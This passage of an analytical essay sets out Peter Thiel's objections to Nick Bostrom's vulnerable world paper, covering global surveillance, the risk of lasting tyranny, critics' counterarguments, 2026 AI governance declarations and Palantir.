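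When Bostrom discusses changing people's motives, he means what they want, such as money, status, revenge or, in a few cases, the destruction of civilization. Thiel turns this into a demand for uniform opinions. He said in the Hoover Institution interview that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views", because diverse views lead some scientists to develop technologies they shouldn't. But people can disagree about politics and science without wanting to destroy a city, so a world without the few who want to destroy civilization, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", could still have a wide range of opinions. Bostrom also lists the loss of unconventional opinion among the dangers of surveillance.

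Thiel could have found better support in an endnote on the "unilateralist's curse", Bostrom's term for the problem that arises when many people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently and can each act alone. Suppose 100 scientists know a dangerous secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of deciding that publishing it would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Here the danger does come from a diversity of views. A 2016 article on the problem, which Bostrom wrote with two others, has "the Case for a Principle of Conformity" in its title. In the 2019 paper, though, he uses the idea to explain why secrets leak and does not propose making scientists think alike.

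### AI and computing power

Thiel described the paper to Cowen as an essay on stopping AI risks, but AI is a minor subject in it. Bostrom's most detailed examples concern bombs, pathogens and the climate. In the main text, AI appears as software that interprets the Panopticon's video and as one possible source of a black ball, alongside biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones. In one endnote, Bostrom says that AI, together with better sensors and drones, may be weakening nuclear deterrence. In another, he imagines a centralized AI police force that would let a ruler kill much of the population without fear of revolt.

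Bostrom also does not propose "global compute governance" anywhere in the text or notes. Thiel later attributed the phrase to the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, in his August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, partially transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He had probably confused the two sources when he spoke to Cowen six months earlier. The mistake is understandable, because Bostrom does want global institutions that can regulate the development of potential black-ball technologies, and controlling the supply of computing power would be one way to do that for AI.

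### The sentence Robinson read out

Peter Robinson misquoted Bostrom in the Hoover interview. Bostrom wrote that the world needs effective global governance "to reliably solve problems that involve challenges of international coordination". Robinson dropped "reliably" and inserted a list that is not Bostrom's, "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". A second transcript, from The Singju Post, has the same wording, so a transcription error is unlikely.

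Both changes favor Thiel's reading. Bostrom acknowledges that states sometimes solve such problems without a strong central authority, and cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Without "reliably", the sentence suggests that states cannot do this.

The list Robinson inserted applies the same remedy to very different dangers. Bostrom wrote the sentence about cases such as "safe first strike", in which governments themselves have strong reasons to attack. For a pathogen that one person could release, he would rely first on policing within each state, and on global governance because some states might refuse to police. But he says elsewhere that advances in biological weapons or AI could create the same problem as the safe first strike, so Robinson changed Bostrom's words more than his position. Thiel did not correct the wording.

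### Fear and public support

Thiel presents the paper as a statement of what educated people already think, but Bostrom called his considerations "under-appreciated" and wrote that they did not seem to play a significant role in recent debates about surveillance or international institutions. Thiel may believe that opinion has since moved. Tuddenham reports that Thiel said in Nashville in 2026 that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Even if that were true, one movement's influence in one industry would not show that the educated public wants global policing.

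Bostrom and Thiel agree that fear could create support for mass surveillance. Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few major cities would make universal surveillance seem an overwhelmingly urgent priority. Thiel told Robinson that nobody would want a surveillance state for its own sake, but "if you're scared enough of these things, that's the weapon".

On Conversations with Tyler, Thiel gave the aftermath of the September 11 attacks as an example. He said he would once have expected chaotic terrorism all over the world, but there was not that much of it, and people instead got the Patriot Act and "incredible tracking of money flows". Bostrom writes in an endnote that the attacks were insignificantly small by his paper's standards. If an attack of that size could lead to lasting new surveillance powers, the destruction of a city could lead to far greater ones.

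Thiel and Bostrom differ about how much fear it would take to make people accept global surveillance. Thiel's Antichrist needs only to talk about Armageddon. Bostrom doubts that talk would be enough, and warns that without an unmistakable disaster the will to act "may never materialize". He considers building the system in calm times instead of waiting for a disaster. Bostrom thinks survival may depend on public support for surveillance, but Thiel sees that support as the trap. A calm, well-meant project in the name of peace and safety would fit Thiel's description of the Antichrist's method.

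Bostrom also describes a path to total surveillance that depends less on fear. Companies track people to target advertisements and set individual prices, consumers accept this for convenience, and governments want the same tools to prevent child abuse and small-scale terrorism or to suppress opponents. Eventually a society could be "one more turn of the screw" from the Panopticon. Thiel leaves this path out of his answer to the plot hole in the Antichrist novels.

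### Tyranny in earlier writing on existential risk

Thiel complains that the usual lists of existential risks leave out a totalitarian world government, but writers on existential risk had discussed it long before he spoke. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, defined these risks as threats that could cause extinction or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would meet the second part of that definition even if it killed no one. In an older interview, Bostrom gave this example, describing a permanent global dystopia in which new technology made it much easier to watch the population and weed out dissidents.

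The economist Caplan (2008) then wrote a 16-page chapter on the subject, *The totalitarian threat*, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that the figure involves guesswork. He also argues that anyone who wants a world government as protection against other catastrophes may be helping to bring about totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. Caplan thus made the core of Thiel's argument, without the theology, 14 years before the Stanford talk.

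People in the movement Thiel criticizes have also written about the subject. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, cites Caplan's chapter in its profile of the problem, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

Thiel is wrong if he means that the field has overlooked tyranny, but he has a fair point about the 2019 paper. Bostrom cites *Global Catastrophic Risks* but not Caplan's chapter in it, and he doesn't estimate how likely a lasting world tyranny is or how much his own remedies would raise that likelihood.

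### Bostrom's response

Bostrom does not appear to have answered Thiel publicly. The closest thing to a response is a podcast interview he gave to the website UnHerd before Thiel's San Francisco lectures. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, overstates the known record when it says that Thiel had called Bostrom the Antichrist several times. In that record, Thiel calls him a mouthpiece and later a legionnaire.

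The commentary also quotes a summary by Jordan Chase-Young, who wrote that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now worried that a "fearful herd mentality" would lead people to crush AI and destroy humanity's future potential. Chase-Young, who introduced the news with "FINALLY", was clearly pleased by the change of mind and may have exaggerated it. But the worry fits what Bostrom wrote in 2019 about permanent stagnation. If the summary is roughly right, Thiel accused Bostrom of wanting to stop science after Bostrom had publicly warned that fear might stop AI.

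## Which danger is greater, and is there a third course?

Bostrom and Thiel fear the same two outcomes: a technological catastrophe and a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. They disagree about how likely each one is, and about whether the policing and governance that Bostrom describes would prevent more harm than they caused. A simple inequality, which neither of them uses, helps to separate these disagreements. If only the two dangers count, building the system is worthwhile only if:

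*fall in the chance of devastation × cost of devastation > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × cost of lasting tyranny*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system would cut the chance of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. Because it would lower the first chance by 8 points and raise the second by 10, the system would be justified only if devastation were more than 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, times as bad as tyranny.

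Whether it is that bad depends on how severe the devastation would be. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Survivors could rebuild after such a disaster, but nobody could undo the tyranny Thiel fears. Someone who cares most about the distant future might therefore reject the system if the expected disaster were of that size, but accept it if the expected disaster were extinction.

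Bostrom is willing to accept some added risk of totalitarianism, but he puts no figures on the comparison. Thiel agrees that the technological dangers are real, so he has little objection to the 10 per cent. He disputes most of the rest, because he expects a world state to fail at preventing catastrophe and considers such a state both likely and irreversible.

### Is a black ball likely?

The economist Robin Hanson questions the starting figure. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post on a draft of Bostrom's paper, he noted that many people in technology believe guns, germs, hacking and other tools are letting smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, but said he had yet to see data showing such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted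 Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. A reader of the post objected that someone who steals a bomb does not pay what it cost to build.

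An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, questions whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom can accept that few do, since his apocalyptic residual is only a tiny share of the population. But if such doubts lowered the chance of devastation to 1 per cent, and the system cut that to 0.2 per cent, devastation would have to be 12.5 times as bad as tyranny for the system to be worthwhile.

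The lack of a trend is weak evidence against a black ball, because a black ball would arrive as a sudden jump. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of bomb yields up to 1944. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and insisted the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen also calculates that energy has little to do with the high cost of nuclear weapons. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, while one American thermonuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne. Private groups lack such weapons mainly because the material is hard to make and governments control it.

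Nielsen then imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nothing there ordinarily burns, so its inhabitants would find fire implausible. Once they understood enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could set the sand alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the story still counters the argument that if civilization were easy to destroy, an accident would have destroyed it already. Accidents produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, and people who understand the subject can search for the dangerous ones directly.

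Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even under the present world order. He assumed this for most of his life and now doubts it. He admits that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both concern every technology that anyone could ever invent. His examples make a black ball plausible but don't show that one is likely, and neither he nor Hanson estimates the probability.

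Hanson also worries that policy based on extreme, unlikely scenarios may go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. This objection applies to Thiel as much as to Bostrom. One could argue for more governance to prevent a homemade pathogen from killing billions, or for less to prevent a permanent world dictatorship, and Hanson sees no easy way to weigh one risk against the other.

### Would a world state make anyone safer?

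The invented numbers are based on the assumption that the system works. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and might even increase it. He makes this part of Thiel's case in more detail than Thiel does.

Tabarrok first points out that the acts in history that came closest to Bostrom's threshold were committed by states. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government might end wars between states, but many of the worst massacres and famines happened within a single state.

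He then argues that such a government would crush dissent, because it could prevent catastrophes for centuries only by holding power that long. It would also discourage harmless inventions, because new industries create new elites, as Europe's feudal landholders discovered when merchants and industrialists demanded influence. Ambitious groups would all try to capture the government, whether or not they cared about existential risk. And a government with the power to prevent harm may not use that power. Most states, for instance, could tax carbon but subsidize fossil fuels instead.

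Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons as a buffer against any attempt to break away, and his Panopticon needs AI that watches everyone. Tabarrok's final point is that such a government would therefore possess two of the most dangerous technologies from the start. He argues that it would also have a reason to seek others, such as bioweapons and killer drones, to stay ahead of its subjects, and that it would stop anyone else from developing antidotes.

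Bostrom's safeguards offer a partial reply. Structured transparency would force anyone who wanted to misuse the system to win over several independent parties, and global governance through cooperation among states would leave no single government to capture. A world government without foreign rivals would lose the usual reason for an arms race, though Tabarrok points out that some of the deadliest wars have been civil wars. However, someone must keep the independent parties independent. A court or newspaper that loses its freedom in one country can still get help from abroad, but under a captured world government there would be no foreign country left to help.

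In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one of Bostrom's defenders argued that strong surveillance need not be permanent. If the most dangerous period is short, the world could police a few kinds of activity heavily and then stop. This plan depends on the people in charge giving up their powers afterwards. Thiel would doubt that they would, since he told Cowen in a discussion of anti-communism that such things "have a tendency to perpetuate themselves".

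Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's former co-editor, proposes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism could also radicalize people, producing a significant part of the apocalyptic residual that the police are trying to catch. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The example is fictional, and on Bostrom's arithmetic a moderately larger residual would add little to the risk.

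Critics do not have to prove that a world state would be more dangerous than the present order. If capture and incompetence meant that a world state cut the chance of devastation only from 10 to 7 per cent, devastation would have to be more than three times as bad as tyranny to justify it. If the chance did not fall at all, a world state would not be justified however much worse devastation was than tyranny.

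### How likely is a world state?

Cowen thinks Thiel is worried about the wrong political danger. On Conversations with Tyler, he suggested that collapse into "disorderly feudalism" was the much greater risk. The United States seemed to him to be becoming more federal, and he found it very hard to imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling much of the Middle East.

Thiel replied by pointing to the Patriot Act and the financial tracking that followed the September 11 attacks. He added that it is now hard even to have an illegal Swiss bank account, and much harder to leave the United States than it was 20 or 30 years ago. These examples support only half of his claim, because the Patriot Act is one country's law and financial tracking relies on governments that remain separate. In Bostrom's terms, states have become better at policing individuals but not much better at governing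 one another. A world of separate surveillance states would be grim, but there would still be places outside each state's control.

Cowen then asked which variables would show whether the West was muddling through. Thiel said he did not think this was "a really empirical question". That answer is odd, because he had just offered bank accounts as evidence, and it makes his forecast hard to check.

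Cowen's objection would still leave Bostrom worried, because disorderly feudalism is an extreme form of the semi-anarchic default condition, with weaker policing and less cooperation than today. If Cowen is right, the 5 per cent chance of tyranny may be too high and the 10 per cent chance of devastation too low, and nobody would be able to build the system.

AI governance is a current comparison, since Thiel now directs much of his warning at AI regulation. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security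 Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and for accountability from the companies that build them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, President Macron had hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a shared framework for evaluating advanced models and state that no single country, company or international organization can manage all the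 risks. President Trump gathered top executives in September to sign a separate agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

None of this is global governance in Bostrom's sense, since any state can stay out. The proposals concern AI models and the companies that make them, and would not put ordinary people under surveillance. Participants at the Barbados summit also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that more countries could have computing power. Thiel could answer that the direction matters more than the present scale, and Guterres does argue from a worldwide danger to worldwide oversight, as the makers of the 1946 film did. But a voluntary declaration is many steps away from a world state with nowhere outside it, and the United States and China have not joined even the declaration.

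### Is there a third course?

Some critics object that Thiel accepts Bostrom's dilemma without offering a way to avoid it. He agrees that technology may destroy civilization and that stopping it everywhere would require a world state, but he says such a state would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. The objection fits the Stanford talk, where he mocked Bostrom's four measures without proposing an alternative. It is less fair to his later interviews, where he proposes continued growth as a third option because he thinks stagnation leads to tyranny.

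But growth alone is not a method for avoiding a black ball, and Thiel offered none when he spoke to Cowen. He compared the task to Odysseus steering between the sea monsters Scylla and Charybdis, with existential risks on one side and totalitarian catastrophe on the other. He conceded that his distrust of muddling through was "not as positive as an agenda". In his view, people who expect to muddle through have stopped thinking, like an investor who hands out checks to everyone on a beach as if buying lottery tickets. This is a reason to make deliberate choices, but it leaves open which ones to make.

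Tabarrok provides the argument for growth that Thiel leaves out. Many dangerous inventions have possible antidotes, such as better vaccines against engineered diseases. If researchers draw many balls from the urn at once, an antidote is more likely to appear before the black ball or together with it. In a simple version of the model, however, the gain is small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote about 45 per cent of the time. Doubling the pace of research helps more because it halves the wait for the antidote, but only if civilization survives that wait.

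A critic in the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* added that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defense may have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok replied that a countermeasure should count as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to work, but this definition assumes that the problem of deployment has already been solved.

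Another course combines protective technology with targeted regulation. Belfield (2023) argued for it that March in the Vox article *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*, a response to Thiel's Oxford Union address. Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, wrote that he did not typically encounter the excessive fear that Thiel blames for stagnation. He also denied that slowing down was the only response to danger, and pointed to people who were speeding up low-carbon steel, vaccines and research on controlling AI. He wanted stricter safety rules for biological laboratories, safety tests for high-risk AI, and international agreements such as the nuclear arms treaties, none of which requires a world state.

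Bostrom supports similar measures, which he calls differential technological development, but thinks they cover only some scenarios. Belfield does not mention Bostrom's paper or explain what regulation could do about a bomb that anyone could make at home. His approach is most promising if dangerous technologies continue to need rare materials, costly equipment or large teams, because regulators can control those.

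Targeted rules can also constrain the wrong groups. Tabarrok argues that a ban on laser isotope separation, one of Bostrom's examples, would restrain companies that want cheaper nuclear power more than North Korea or Iran. Still, he accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile, and notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons.

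A workable middle course would make the full system harder to justify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that targeted measures cut the chance of devastation from 10 to 5 per cent and raised the chance of tyranny only from 5 to 6 per cent. Moving to the full system would then cut the chance of devastation by another 3 percentage points but raise the chance of tyranny by 9. To justify that move, devastation would have to be more than three times as bad as tyranny, instead of 1.25 times.

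Ćirković proposes looking for black balls in advance by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could identify the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to that of a driver who despairs of fixing a broken car because it has thousands of parts, when a good mechanic could find the fault. But mechanics can draw on experience of many failed cars, and there is no such experience with black balls. An accurate map would also help anyone who wanted to use a black ball. Nielsen warns that naming such a danger may be almost enough to bring it about, and he suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

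Nielsen asks whether anyone could design surveillance that increases liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and that companies like it seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He would like to learn why, and to build strong guarantees into a system that detects catastrophic plots and leaves other freedoms alone, but he has no design yet. Apple is a poor model for a world government, since its customers can leave and, as Nielsen says, it has no power of life and death over them.

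### The Palantir objection

Thiel's critics also point out that he co-founded Palantir, whose data-analysis tools a world surveillance state could use. The columnist Ross Douthat put this to him in a *New York Times* interview on 26 June 2025 (*Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, 2025). In the exchange as quoted by *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist? NYT Didn’t Think to Ask* (2025), a Nerd Reich blog post hostile to Thiel, Douthat imagined an Antichrist who would end technological progress but keep what Palantir had built, and asked whether Thiel might accidentally hasten the Antichrist's arrival. Thiel answered that there were "all these different scenarios" and said, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he did not think so either.

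A commenter on the blog of Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defended the company more fully, arguing that it was created to prevent more authoritarianism than it enables. Bostrom defends his proposal similarly, suggesting that a careful surveillance project might forestall a cruder one. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for Palantir needs a further reason to reject it for Bostrom's proposal.

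A world state could be as dangerous as Thiel believes even if he profits from tools it would use, so the objection does not refute his argument. But it gives readers a reason to check whom he chooses to warn about. Fortune (2026) observes that the regulatory apparatus he distrusts includes people who want Palantir to explain its surveillance algorithms. The objection also weakens his account of how tyranny would arise, since national governments can buy such tools through ordinary contracts, without a prophet of Armageddon or a world state. When Douthat asked Thiel about an accident, Thiel replied about his own intentions.
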